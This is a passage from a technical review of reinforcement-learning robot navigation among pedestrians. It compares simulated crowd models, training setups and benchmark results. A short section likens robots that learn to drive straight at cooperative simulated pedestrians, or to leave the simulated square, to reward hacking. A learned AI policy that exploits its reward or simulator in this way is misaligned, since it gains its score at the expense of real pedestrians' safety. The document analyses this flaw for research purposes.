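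The example also suggests a more general argument for invisibility. Swerving for someone who would have yielded loses the robot 0.043, the value of one second, while driving straight at someone who does not yield loses it 0.551 compared with swerving, almost 13 times as much. A designer who doesn't know how often people will yield therefore has good reason to assume they won't.

A policy can still learn to drive close to people when the simulated pedestrians never react to it. In FAPL's tests with five pedestrians, the graph policy RGL was the fastest learned method, at 22.9 s, but it spent 28.8 per cent of the time within 0.3 m of someone. With 15 pedestrians, this rose to 47.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe its driving as aggressive, although the pedestrians had never made way for it. RGL normally receives people's velocities and a view in all directions. It had neither in these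 tests, so some of the close passes may have been due to poor information.

### How much ORCA depends on cooperation

ORCA is a fixed, untrained rule, so it is useful for measuring the effect of cooperation. In the Lausanne tests, a robot steered by ORCA succeeded in 43 per cent of runs when the pedestrians could not see it, and in 99 per cent when they could see it and did their share of the avoiding.

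But the two tests differed in safety margin as well as cooperation. The Lausanne group added 0.1 m to ORCA's radius in the visible setting, which also protects against collisions because the robot can pass closer than it planned without touching anyone.

A safety margin can make a large difference even when pedestrians don't cooperate. In *Robot Crowd Navigation in Dynamic Environment with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2023) gave an invisible ORCA robot a margin of 0.2, presumably in metres, because it was otherwise prone to collisions. They report success rates of 93.4 per cent with six pedestrians and 92.8 per cent with nine. The added safety made the robot slower. It took 14.0 s with six pedestrians and 16.2 s with nine, compared with 11.4 and 11.8 s for SARL.

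The Wuhan group's pedestrians also received new goals on arrival, as in the curvature study, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over 43 per cent came from the margin. We also can't attribute the whole 56-percentage-point gap in the Lausanne results to cooperation. To find out, researchers would have to run ORCA with the same radius and crowd layout in both settings.

Among the learned policies in the Lausanne tests, CADRL benefited most when the simulated pedestrians could see the robot. Its collision rate fell from 22 to 3 per cent, while its average time hardly changed. Pedestrians who avoid the robot can make up for its mistakes, so a good result in a test where they can see it is weak evidence of how the policy would do without their help.

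SARL's average time was also almost the same in both settings. If it had learned to force its way through in the visible setting, it would probably have arrived sooner there. But only the visible setting included a comfort penalty, which may have offset any time gained.

Policies can also learn from demonstrations to rely on cooperation. The Wuhan group recorded 500,000 steps of the invisible ORCA robot in each of their two settings and trained policies on the recordings alone. The table shows each policy's success rate.

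| Policy | 6 pedestrians | 9 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Copies the recorded actions | 85.6% | 80.2% |
| Also learns from the recorded rewards | 89.4% | 86.0% |
| Also uses an attention network over space and time | 98.4% | 97.6% |

The copying policy did worse than ORCA. Learning from rewards helped, probably because the recordings show which of ORCA's choices ended in a collision when nobody made way. The attention network helped more. A policy that learns from ORCA can therefore do considerably better than ORCA if it has a suitable network and information about how each choice turned out.

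### Training with one crowd and testing with another

The most direct way to test whether a policy depends on its training pedestrians is to change the pedestrians after training. *Towards Generalizable Safety* does this with a policy that accounts for the uncertainty of its pedestrian predictions. The table shows the results when the test pedestrians ignored the robot.

| Pedestrians in training | Success | Collisions |
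|---|---|---|
| Ignored the robot | 96.93% | 2.93% |
| Avoided the robot | 50.48% | 49.52% |

The policy trained with cooperative pedestrians reached its goal in about half of the runs and hit someone in the rest. No run timed out, so excessive caution did not cause the failures. One run can contain several encounters, so the chance of a collision in each encounter can be much lower than half. With five risky encounters per run, for example, a collision chance of about 13 per cent in each would make half of the runs fail.

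When the pedestrians in the test avoided the robot, both policies had low collision rates. The policy trained with pedestrians who ignored the robot had the lower rate, even though the other had trained with pedestrians who avoided it. Cooperative pedestrians may have made small risks worthwhile in training, as in the 95 per cent row of the break-even table. The policy trained without cooperation leaves more room, and pedestrians who avoid the robot add to that room.

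This is strong evidence that a policy can depend heavily on cooperation. It also supports training with an invisible robot, at least for avoiding collisions. But the test crowd is an extreme case because nobody in it reacts to the robot. Some real people do make way, so the policy trained with cooperative pedestrians would probably fail less often among them.

*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* trains the robot in "ghost mode", in which pedestrians are unaware of it, but evaluates it only with pedestrians who react to it. The evaluation also uses scenarios that the robot has not seen in training. These scenarios make the test harder, but the pedestrians' reactions probably make it easier, so a good result would not show how the robot copes with people who ignore it.

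*Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (2026) trains a policy against fast obstacles that move in straight lines, then tests it among pedestrians who follow reciprocal velocity obstacles, the rule that preceded ORCA. A reactivity coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how many of the moving agents react to the robot. It is 0.2 in a simulated forest with six moving agents and 0.6 in a square with 20. If the coefficient is a proportion, about one agent reacts in the forest and 12 in the square.

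The paper justifies the higher value by saying that people in dense crowds are usually more responsive. This may be realistic, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The robot could do well in the square because it handles dense crowds or because most of the crowd is avoiding it. Testing the same square with several coefficients would separate these explanations.

*Learning When to Adapt* (2026) comes closer to measuring the drawbacks of caution by comparing several policies in reactive and non-reactive crowds. One version of a policy called GenSafeNav, labelled "Cons." (presumably for "conservative"), succeeded in 97.2 per cent of runs when people did not react and in every run when they did. But people making way apparently shortened its average path only slightly, from about 16.5 m to 16.2 m.

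A second version trained in all five of the study's scenarios. In reactive crowds its path was shorter, at 13.92 m, but its success rate in non-reactive crowds fell to 91.92 per cent. The paper's own method, RCRA, estimates how reactive people are and adjusts the robot's behaviour accordingly. With RCRA, the robot's path in reactive crowds was 11.01 m, and it succeeded in 95.52 per cent of runs in non-reactive crowds.

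These results suggest that a robot needs both variety in training and a way to recognise which kind of person it is dealing with. RCRA took a shorter path than the conservative policy but failed slightly more often in non-reactive crowds. ORCA and the planner BRNE, which both rely on people to avoid the robot, succeeded less often when people did not react.

The study also tested the policies on a physical robot with three pedestrians, one of whom did not react. In the 30 scored trials per policy, the pedestrians were virtual and followed ORCA. In the demonstrations with real people, participants were told either to keep walking or to yield, so the demonstrations show that the system runs on a robot, but not how often people would yield without instructions.

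### What a robot cannot learn from people who ignore it

In 2016, Chen and colleagues wrote that a key to solving the freezing robot problem was to account for how agents affect one another. A robot that is invisible to the simulated pedestrians cannot learn how it affects them, because they move exactly as they would without it. In training, it never experiences a person stepping aside because it slowed down early, or a gap opening because it moved slowly towards a doorway.

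A robot with no such experience may take unnecessary detours or wait for a gap when people would have let it through. In the break-even example, the robot loses only one second by swerving for a pedestrian who would have yielded. It could lose much more time in a crowd that blocks the whole corridor, because waiting does not help if no gap opens by itself.

The long paths in *Learning When to Adapt* are the best evidence for this drawback, although they come from only a few policies. Other reports of waiting and detours are harder to attribute to invisibility. In a Lausanne test case with an invisible robot, an LSTM policy slowed sharply between 4 and 8 s into the run, while CADRL drove past the same people aggressively. In the Wuhan group's test with nine pedestrians, CADRL averaged 25.0 s and SARL 11.8 s. Since the pedestrians ignored the robot in all these runs, the differences must come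 from the policies and their training.

The clearest test would be to train the same network twice, once with a robot that the simulated pedestrians can see and once with a robot they cannot, then compare the two policies' travel times among people who react. Collision rates, such as those in *Towards Generalizable Safety*, do not show whether the safer policy was also slower.

Training with an invisible robot may also make the policy rely too heavily on precise timing. The simulated pedestrians never hesitate because of the robot, so it can learn to slip through narrow gaps. Suppose it plans to pass 0.25 m behind a person walking at 1.2 m/s, just outside the usual comfort distance. If the person notices the robot and slows to 0.8 m/s for half a second, they end up 0.2 m further back than planned, and the gap shrinks to 0.05 m.

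This risk is an inference that the tests described here did not measure. The policy trained while invisible to pedestrians had a low collision rate among reactive ones, which counts against it. But simulated pedestrians who follow a rule such as ORCA react smoothly and widen the gap, whereas a real person may stop suddenly or step to the wrong side. Li and Garcke acknowledge that a crowd that never reacts does not fully capture how people and robots interact.

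### Recorded people and benchmark crowds

Replaying recorded pedestrians can make a test more realistic. The simulator moves each person along their recorded path, so their speeds, pauses and distances from one another are real. Neither ORCA nor the social force model can guarantee this.

People in a replay do not react to the robot, because the recording is fixed. A recorded person may walk into the back of a robot that is standing still, and the program may count the collision against the robot. If the robot takes the place of someone in the recording, the others make room for that person's original path, not the robot's. A replay can therefore test how well a policy handles realistic movement, but not whether it exploits people or cooperates with them.

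Simulated test crowds can react. *Crowd against the machine* (2021) presents an open benchmark that tests robots in standard crowd situations. It argues for simulation because tests with real people usually involve too few participants to form a crowd. It also warns that simulation cannot replace real tests, since human behaviour is even harder to simulate than a robot.

The benchmark measures efficiency, collision risk, and how much the robot disturbs the crowd's movement. The last measure can expose a robot that arrives quickly by making everyone else walk around it. It would be useless if the simulated pedestrians couldn't see the robot, because the disturbance would always be zero.

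Engineers also face this problem when they use crowd-simulation rules to steer a robot directly. In *From Crowd Simulation to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Fraichard and Levesy (2020) tested three representative techniques after relaxing two assumptions that would not hold for a real robot. They concluded that all three would cause collisions in the real world, though one was more promising than the others. They studied the rules themselves, not policies trained against them, but their results show that a rule can produce convincing simulated crowds without being safe enough to control a robot.

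### Is the reward at fault, or the simulated world?

Exploiting cooperative pedestrians resembles reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In FAPL's example of a robot that keeps turning around to avoid people, the reward leaves out something that matters. With cooperative pedestrians, the reward may be reasonable, since the robot earns it by arriving quickly without hitting anyone. But the simulated pedestrians yield more reliably than real ones, so in the simulator the robot can do both by driving straight.

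Li and Garcke added walls because some robots in their tests also exploited the simulated world, by leaving the square. Making the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians is a similar correction, because it too changes the robot's training environment.

A more realistic simulation would still not solve everything. In the break-even example, if 95 per cent of pedestrians yield both in training and in reality, the robot still does best by driving straight, and it hits someone in one encounter out of 20. No designer would want this, so the penalty of 0.25 must be too small here. If 99 per cent yielded, the penalty would have to be about 5.9 to make swerving the better choice.

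If every pedestrian yielded, no collision penalty would make a difference. The robot would be safe but inconsiderate, because the reward does not count the time other people lose. CADRL's deduction addresses this, but only if the robot can delay the simulated pedestrians. An invisible robot never delays them, so a designer who wants the robot to learn how its driving delays other people needs at least some pedestrians who react.

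## Training against more varied and learned pedestrians

A simulator can contain some pedestrians who react to the robot and others who don't. GA3C-CADRL's training included a few agents that did not cooperate. Later researchers have trained one policy with several avoidance rules, modelled how a walker interprets another's movements, or taken the crowd from recordings of real people.

### Two rules in one training run

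*Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained a single PPO policy with both ORCA and social force pedestrians. The policy receives two maps of the 6 m square around the robot. One shows everything the sensors detect, and the other marks only the pedestrians and their velocities.

Training collects experience from four environments in parallel, each with four pedestrians and two robots that share the policy. Two environments place everyone at random among fixed obstacles, and the other two place everyone on a circle. In each pair, one environment uses ORCA and the other uses the social force model.

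Yao and colleagues never mix the two kinds of pedestrian in one crowd, because ORCA pedestrians rely on others to do their share of the avoiding and would collide with the social force ones. The policy therefore learns about both ways of avoiding others but never encounters them in the same crowd, though it often would on a street.

For comparison, the researchers trained one policy with ORCA pedestrians only and another with social force pedestrians only. They tested these two and the mixed policy in five scenarios, with 500 environments each: the random and circular layouts with ORCA pedestrians, the same layouts with social force pedestrians, and a circle with five robots and no pedestrians. Each single-rule policy beat the other among the pedestrians it had trained with, and neither did well among the five robots. The mixed policy had the highest success rate in all five scenarios, even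 against single-rule policies tested among their own training pedestrians, perhaps because each rule produces encounters that the other rarely does.

This is good evidence that a policy fits the rule it trains with, and that adding a second rule need not make it worse at the first. It is weaker evidence that the mixed policy would cope with a third rule, because the only other agents in the tests were robots, and every training environment already contained two robots. Pohland and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained their robot with noisy ORCA pedestrians, then tested it with some who followed CADRL or walked in straight lines.

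A robot that follows one rule can do badly among pedestrians who follow another. On the circle, a robot steered by ORCA succeeded in 86.2 per cent of runs with ORCA pedestrians but 21.6 per cent with social force pedestrians, while the mixed policy succeeded in over 99 per cent of both. Without the separate pedestrian map, the policy's success rates were 8 to 13 percentage points lower.

The simulated pedestrians walked at no more than 0.5 m/s, less than half normal walking pace. Yao and colleagues also ran the policy on a TurtleBot in halls and a narrow corridor. They report, without giving counts, that it succeeded in most of these environments but occasionally failed to avoid a person straight ahead.

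A designer can also vary the settings of a single rule. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a method that randomises the radius, speed and time horizon of ORCA pedestrians, so that some keep more space, walk faster or react earlier. All of them still follow a rule that assumes the other agent will make half of the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. Another method rewards a crowd model for behaving in distinguishable ways, which leads to different separation distances.

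### A pedestrian who interprets movements

ORCA and social force pedestrians respond to where others are and how they are moving. They do not try to work out on which side someone intends to pass. People do, and sometimes get it wrong: two walkers step to the same side, correct themselves at the same moment and block each other again. Siebinga (2024), in *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*, built a pedestrian model that reproduces this. Each simulated walker goes through these steps, 20 times a second:

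1. The walker has a plan for the next 7 s, which initially means walking straight ahead at 1.3 m/s.
2. It observes the other person's position exactly, but takes about half a second to register changes in velocity and heading.
3. It forms a belief about where the other person will be, which combines three possibilities. Carrying on in the current direction always has a weight of 0.5. Passing on the left and passing on the right share the remaining 0.5, and a side gets more weight when the other person moves towards it.
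4. It calculates a perceived risk, which is high if the other person is likely to be within 0.3 m sideways when the two meet, or if the plan leads off the pavement.
5. If the risk exceeds a personal threshold, the walker looks for a new plan that brings it down to 75 per cent of that threshold.

The belief becomes less certain further into the future. For someone who carries on in the same direction, the standard deviation of the predicted sideways position after t seconds is

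σ = ½ · (0.2 / 3) · t²

in metres. Two people who approach each other at 1.3 m/s each are 13 m apart 5 s before they meet, and σ is then 0.83 m, a third of the width of the 2.5 m pavement. At 3 s it is 0.30 m, and at 1 s only 0.03 m. A slight turn therefore tells the walker little at 13 m and a great deal at 5 m.

Siebinga counted an encounter as a sidewalk salsa if both walkers chose a side and then changed it at least once. This happened in 6 of 100 runs when the walkers were identical and met head-on. It never happened when they started slightly to different sides or had different risk thresholds. It happened 3 times when both expected others to pass on the same side, and 26 times when their expectations conflicted. A quarter of the runs with conflicting expectations ended in a collision, which Siebinga attributes to the simulated walkers being unable to speak or gesture.

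### What the robot learned to signal

In *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model*, Siebinga and Abbink (2025) used this model as a training partner. The robot first practised for 1,000 episodes alone and 1,000 with a pedestrian who stood still, then 10,000 with the full model. One version of the robot received rewards for progress and arrival, and penalties for collisions and rough driving. A second, risk-averse version also received a small penalty based on the risk that the pedestrian perceived. A simulator can provide this risk value because it is part of the pedestrian model, and the robot does not need it after training.

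The researchers then simulated 200 encounters with each version and 200 with a robot steered by the social force model. None of the 600 ended in a collision, but the robots behaved differently:

- The social force robot stayed in the middle until it was close to the pedestrian. The pedestrian's perceived risk reached the threshold in almost every encounter.
- The basic robot moved to one side early and then drove parallel to the pavement. This lowered the perceived risk substantially.
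- The risk-averse robot stayed in the middle at first, then turned so that it was clearly heading away from the pedestrian's path. The perceived risk almost never reached the threshold, and the pedestrian hardly had to steer or sidestep.

The robot learned to show its intention without being programmed to, because the pedestrian reacted to what the robot's movements suggested. A robot invisible to the pedestrian could not have learned this. The risk penalty resembles CADRL's deduction for delaying the other agent, since both reduce the robot's score when it burdens someone else, but the risk penalty has the advantage of applying before any time is lost.

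Siebinga and Abbink warn that nobody has validated the model on real pedestrians. This is difficult because existing recordings of pedestrians include no reported sidewalk salsas, and one researcher tried and failed to provoke them in a laboratory. Until the model is validated, the experiment shows that a robot can learn to communicate with it, but not that people would understand the robot.

The risk-averse robot's late turn illustrates the problem. The robot apparently waits because the model gives little weight to a heading seen from far away. A person might well notice a robot moving aside at 12 m and would then prefer the basic robot's early move. In the hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, robots that signalled early which side they would take resolved encounters with real people sooner.

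The study also does not count sidewalk salsas, although its purpose is to prevent them. Siebinga and Abbink varied the pedestrian's threshold and starting position, but they do not mention conflicting expectations about passing sides, which caused most of the salsas in the original model. Both robots swerved before the pedestrian was close enough to require it, and sped up near the end to collect the arrival reward sooner.

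### A crowd of simulated bodies

The salsa model describes what a walker believes and treats the body simply, whereas *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) puts most of its detail into the body. Its simulator gives each pedestrian a humanoid body with 24 driven joints and controls it at two levels.

A diffusion model first generates a path for the next 5 s, taking into account the person's past path, the paths of neighbours and a map of obstacles. A second network then moves the joints so that the body follows this path. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, with many simulated bodies practising in parallel on a graphics card. Its reward at each step is

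r = r_style + 0.5 · r_task

The task reward encourages the pedestrian to follow the path, save energy and avoid walking backwards. The style reward comes from another network that compares the simulated movements with recordings of real people, so it is high only if the pedestrian walks like a person.

The recordings were 2,848 clips of walking, running, turning and sidestepping from the motion-capture collection AMASS. Xia and colleagues also used AMASS to measure realism. They divided its poses into 50 groups and found that their pedestrians covered 92 per cent of the groups, compared with 34 per cent for the animated people supplied with the simulator Isaac Sim. Their pedestrians also differed less from AMASS overall, scoring 0.327 against 0.771. The Isaac Sim people did better on another measure, apparently the average distance from a pose to the nearest group, at 0.229 against 0.305.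 The new pedestrians therefore move in more varied ways, but some of their poses are less typical.

A further test kept the joint controller but replaced the diffusion model with the social force model. With social force paths, 74.2 per cent of pedestrians reached their goals and the rate of collisions between agents was 17.2 per cent. With diffusion paths, the figures were 88.7 and 7.8 per cent. This shows that the simulated bodies can follow the diffusion model's paths, but not that people would choose them.

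None of these measurements covers how people react to a robot. The program can include a robot in the diffusion model by listing it among a pedestrian's neighbours, but the pedestrian will then presumably treat the robot like another person.

Xia and colleagues also do not show that a robot learns better with their pedestrians, because they report no policy trained in the same scenes with simpler ones. They trained a policy that uses the direction in which people's bodies face, and found that it earned more reward when more robots trained in parallel. But each run lasted 16,000 simulator steps, so runs with more robots also collected more experience. The policy then drove a physical robot through a school corridor and a crowded lobby without further tuning. The paper describes individual encounters there but gives no success rates.

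Simulating the detailed bodies also takes a lot of computing. With 64 pedestrians and no robots, the simulator processed about 175 pedestrian steps per second. Detailed bodies should be most useful for robots that rely on cameras, because a policy that receives only positions and velocities gets no information about arm movements.

### Realistic streets with familiar pedestrians

Xia and colleagues list eight simulators for navigation among people, including their own. Six move pedestrians by rules, mostly ORCA or the social force model, and one replays recorded paths. Some of the six have photorealistic graphics, so their scenes can look much more realistic than the pedestrians' behavior.

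The same is true of recent urban simulators. MetaUrban (2024) generates street blocks with varying numbers of objects and moving agents. PPO policies succeeded in about 70 per cent of its test scenes and 64 per cent of scenes of an unfamiliar kind. Its developers leave it to future research to give people individual traits, such as a job, a personality or a purpose. UrbanVerse (2026) builds streets from city-tour videos, but researchers who tested navigation policies in four of its streets still filled those streets with social force pedestrians.

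Even when the pedestrians follow a better rule, their reaction to the robot is often simply turned on or off. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* uses a version of the social force model that tracks which way each person faces. Its pedestrians ignore the robot throughout training and react to it throughout testing.

### Recorded, rule-based and predicted people compared

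*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, the source of the test in the UrbanVerse streets, compares types of training pedestrians most directly. The researchers turned 33.8 hours of walking-tour videos into 6,075 training episodes. A program reconstructs the walkable ground and the path of every visible person. The robot can then drive freely while the recorded people follow their original paths.

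The researchers trained the same policy with three kinds of pedestrian in the same scenes. Replayed pedestrians follow their recorded paths and never react. Social force pedestrians also head along their recorded paths, but avoid the robot and one another. The third kind move as predicted by Trajectron++, a network that predicts a person's next movements from their recent path and the recent paths of those around them, including the robot. The researchers trained Trajectron++ on their own videos.

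The table shows success rates in per cent, with pedestrian collisions in brackets. The first three test columns use videos from cities not in the training set. The last column uses Arena, a separate simulator with reactive social force pedestrians, and its policies were trained for longer.

| Pedestrians in training | Test: replayed | Test: social force | Test: Trajectron++ | Test: Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
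| Replayed | 91.4 (4.4) | 93.4 (1.8) | 91.9 (4.1) | 81.2 (13.8) |
| Social force | 75.6 (21.1) | 88.7 (7.6) | 75.5 (21.8) | 58.1 (39.4) |
| Trajectron++ | 90.0 (5.7) | 93.3 (2.3) | 91.3 (5.2) | 70.0 (20.0) |

The policy trained with replayed recordings of people did best in every column, even among social force pedestrians. The researchers conclude that preserving the variety of recorded movement helps more than approximating it with a reactive model.

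The collision figures suggest another explanation. Each policy collided less than half as often with social force pedestrians as with replayed ones, so the social force pedestrians clearly made way. Trajectron++ pedestrians are supposed to react to the robot, but they seem to have done little to avoid it, since their collision rates were almost the same as those of replayed pedestrians. The results may therefore mainly show, as other experiments have, that a robot trained with pedestrians who make way for it does badly among pedestrians who don't.

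This doesn't explain why the social force policy also failed so often in Arena, where the pedestrians follow the social force model too. The two simulators may use different settings for the model, in which case the policy had learned to rely on one version of it.

In scripted encounters between a four-legged robot and people, the replay policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the Trajectron++ policy in 15. The replay policy also did better in simulation, but the four-trial difference here could be due to chance.

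The replayed world also gives the robot an advantage it would not have on a street. The recorded people made room for the person carrying the camera, and the robot starts near that person's path and heads for a point further along it. If the robot follows roughly the same route, it benefits from that room. It has no such advantage in Arena, which may partly explain why all three policies did worse there.

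### Why an accurate prediction can still mislead a robot

Developers usually judge a prediction network such as Trajectron++ by how closely it matches recorded paths. But to train a robot, the network must predict how a person would respond if the robot did something else. A close match to recorded paths doesn't guarantee that it can do this well.

A recording contains 100 encounters in a corridor. In 60 of them, the oncoming person is attentive and ready to step aside. In the other 40, they are looking at a phone and will not. The recorded walker can see the difference. They walk straight on in 57 of the first 60 encounters, but in only 2 of the other 40. Among the 59 encounters in which the walker went straight, the other person made way in 57. In symbols,

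P(makes way | walker goes straight) = 57/59 ≈ 0.97

A network that reproduces this figure will match the recordings very well. But if a robot goes straight in all 100 encounters, only 60 people make way:

P(makes way | do(robot goes straight)) = 0.60

The "do" means that the robot's action is set from outside and no longer depends on what the other person is like. In the previous section's break-even example, driving straight was the better choice if more than about 93 per cent of people yielded. A robot trained in a simulator that uses the first figure would therefore learn to drive straight and hit 40 people out of 100.

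The error arises because the recorded walker saw a phone that was not in the network's input, so more recordings of the same kind would not correct it. Recordings also contain few examples of behavior specific to robots, such as stopping abruptly in a doorway or crossing a busy hall at 0.5 m/s. Most show only people walking among other people, and people may give a robot more or less room than they give each other.

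*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) distinguishes the two tasks for cars. Passive prediction extrapolates what everyone will do, while conditional prediction estimates how another driver's path would shift in response to the robot's planned action. A pedestrian simulator needs conditional prediction, but a network that takes the robot's plan as input can still have learned the misleading 97 per cent.

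The size of such errors among pedestrians is unknown, but *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) measured a similar error in predicting battery use. Unexpected obstacles confounded the link between a robot's speed and its battery use. Predictions that corrected for the obstacles had smaller errors than those based on the observed association, whether obstacles appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of runs.

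Robots are well suited to collecting better data. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) points out that a researcher can instruct a robot to act differently, so its ordinary operation can show what its actions cause. The random-side controller in the hallway study did this by choosing a passing side without regard to the person. A pedestrian model fitted to many such encounters would avoid the error in the example.

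### Pedestrians trained to cause collisions

Reinforcement learning can also train the simulated pedestrians, using a separate reward. In *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023) trained pedestrians to collide with automated vehicles, to find failures that realistic pedestrians would rarely expose.

Adversarial training would be harder to use for a robot in a crowd. Someone who walks at 1.3 m/s can always run into a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, so a collision is weak evidence of a flaw in the policy. A designer would have to limit the pedestrian to plausible mistakes, such as looking away or changing sides late, which again requires knowing how people behave. Adversarial pedestrians are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often a robot will fail. A robot trained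 only with them would probably learn to stay away from everyone.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a pedestrian that learns to cross a road safely. Vehicles do not give way during its training, so that it cannot learn to rely on them. This is the invisible-robot setting with the roles reversed, and it probably has a similar drawback, because a pedestrian trained without yielding cars has not learned how people respond when a car slows down for them.

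### Can variety make up for a lack of realism?

No pedestrian model is fully realistic, so some designers hope that training the robot against a wide enough range of imperfect ones will work. If the simulated pedestrians range from those that give way most readily to those that give way least, real people should fall somewhere in between.

The internet-video study provides good evidence that variety helps. Policies trained on 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the videos succeeded in 81.8, 88.2 and 91.4 per cent of test episodes, although all trained for the same number of steps. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 13.5 to 4.4 per cent. The recordings were equally realistic in each case, so the improvement came from seeing more situations.

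The same study also shows that a varied crowd that reacts to the robot in the wrong way can be worse for training than one that doesn't react at all. Its social force pedestrians headed along the recorded paths, so they came from the same cities and took much the same routes as the replayed people. They differed mainly in how they reacted to the robot, and this lowered the success rate among replayed people by 16 points.

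The proportions in the mixture matter too, because training maximises the average reward over all encounters. In the break-even example, the robot should make opposite choices in a crowd where 95 per cent of people yield and one where 80 per cent do, although both crowds contain yielding and stubborn people. Even with a wide variety of simulated pedestrians, the designer's choice of proportions is an assumption about how often real people yield.

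A robot depends less on this assumption if it can tell which people are aware of it. In *Exploring Social Motion Latent Space and Human Awareness for Effective Robot Navigation* (2023), the robot's input includes whether each simulated person is aware of it, and aware people tend to yield. When everyone was aware, the robot succeeded in every run and took 10.38 s on average. When the researchers told the robot that these same people were unaware, it still succeeded in every run but took longer and kept further away from them. The simulator provides this information exactly, but a robot on the street would have to infer it from cues such as gaze and posture, and would sometimes be wrong.

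## Crowds denser than in training, and people who move together

Even if simulated pedestrians react to the robot exactly as people do, the robot may meet a larger or denser crowd than any in its training, or one in which people walk in groups. These changes are easy to confuse, but a policy that copes with one can fail at another.

### More people or less room

The GA3C-CADRL tests with ten agents used a larger square than those with eight, so there were more agents but at a lower density. Likewise, the 40-agent test shows that the policy can handle many agents, but not necessarily in tight spaces.

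In their 2025 study of path curvature, Zhou and colleagues changed the number of pedestrians and their density together. They trained the same network separately with five pedestrians on a circle of 4 m radius (about 0.10 people per square metre) and with 20 on a circle of 6 m radius (0.18), then tested each policy in both crowds. The table shows success rates for the version without the curvature penalty.

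| Pedestrians in training | Tested with 5 | Tested with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 87.0% |

The success rate of the policy trained with five pedestrians fell by 25 percentage points in the larger crowd, almost entirely because of collisions. Part of this loss is due to the harder task, since even the policy trained with 20 pedestrians succeeded in only 87.0 per cent of runs there. The other 19 points come from training in the smaller crowd. Training with 20 pedestrians also gave a higher success rate among five. The experiment does not show whether the number of people or the density caused the loss.

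### Why accepting more people is not enough

A network that accepts a list of any length may still receive values outside the range it was trained on. Many training programs normalise each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a network has places for 25 people but is trained with at most 16. During training, the 17th place always holds the same filler value, say a distance of 10 m, so its standard deviation is almost zero, say 0.01 m. When a 17th person appears 2 m away, the normalised input is (2 − 10)/0.01, or −800.

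Attention needs no filler values, but its weights must add up to 1, so a dangerous person's weight can shrink as the crowd grows. If that person scores 2 points higher than everyone else, their weight is 0.65 in a crowd of five and 0.27 in a crowd of 21.

The free space also shrinks. At 0.10 people per square metre, the average spacing is about 3.2 m, so a robot 0.6 m wide fits easily between two people of the same width. At 2.33 people per square metre, the spacing is about 0.65 m, which leaves 5 cm between the two people. The robot then has to wait for a gap or rely on people to make one. ORCA may find no permissible velocity and stop.

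Penalties for getting close to people can add up until stopping is the robot's best choice. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.8 for arriving, the trip takes five steps, and each person within the comfort distance subtracts 0.05 per step. With one person that close at every step, the total reward for the trip is 0.55. With four, the penalties come to 1.0 and the total is −0.2, so a robot that can stand still in a clear spot without penalty will do that.

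### Training with 16 people and testing with 21

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) presents PSS-Social, a policy designed for crowds denser than those in training. They trained it with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 m square and tested it with up to 21, or 2.33 people per square metre. They estimate that SARL's original tests had 0.10 people per square metre and DS-RNN's up to 0.40.

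The policy is an ordinary network with a fixed number of inputs:

1. The robot's position and velocity, and the direction and distance of its goal.
2. The relative positions and velocities of the nearest people, sorted by distance, up to a fixed cap. Any places beyond the cap always hold the filler value, in training and afterwards.
3. A few numbers that summarise the whole crowd, such as how many people are within certain distances and how those nearby are moving on average. The program limits each number to a fixed range.

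The reward adds a potential-based term to the usual rewards and collision penalties. The potential is

Φ = −w_g · d_g − η · (w_I · C_I + w_P · C_P)

where d_g is the distance to the goal and the w's are weights. C_I adds up penalties for people in the robot's intimate zone, and C_P does the same for the wider personal zone. The factor η gets smaller as more people come near.

At each step, the robot receives the discounted change in this potential, so it loses reward when it moves close to someone and regains it when it moves away. Staying close brings no further penalty, so penalties do not accumulate over time as in the example above. The factor η also limits how much the penalties grow with the number of people.

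The drawback is that the same close pass is penalized less when more people are around. Flögel and colleagues' averaged penalty has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues report collisions and freezing but not distances, so we can't tell how closely PSS-Social passes people.

The shaping may also change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues' guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy requires the potential to be zero wherever a run ends, and the printed algorithm does not reset it to zero. Zhang and colleagues do not claim the guarantee, but their reason is that the potential uses information the robot cannot observe.

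### What the density tests found

The main measure is safe success, the percentage of runs in which the robot reaches its goal without touching anyone. Each figure is calculated from 500 runs. LSTM-RL is a recurrent policy that has the same input as PSS-Social, a list of the nearest people, but is trained without the potential-based term.

| People | Per m² | PSS-Social | LSTM-RL | DS-RNN | SARL | ORCA |
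|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.22 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 95.2 |
| 13 | 1.44 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 93.8 |
| 15 | 1.67 | 94.8 | 85.8 | 36.2 | 34.0 | 92.8 |
| 17 | 1.89 | 94.0 | 83.6 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 87.8 |
| 19 | 2.11 | 93.6 | 80.8 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 83.6 |
| 21 | 2.33 | 86.4 | 74.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 74.8 |

The paper shows the shares of collisions and timeouts only in a chart without numbers, but it reports that PSS-Social reached its goal in more than 98 per cent of runs at every density. The policy therefore almost never froze, but with 21 people it must have hit someone on the way in roughly one run out of eight.

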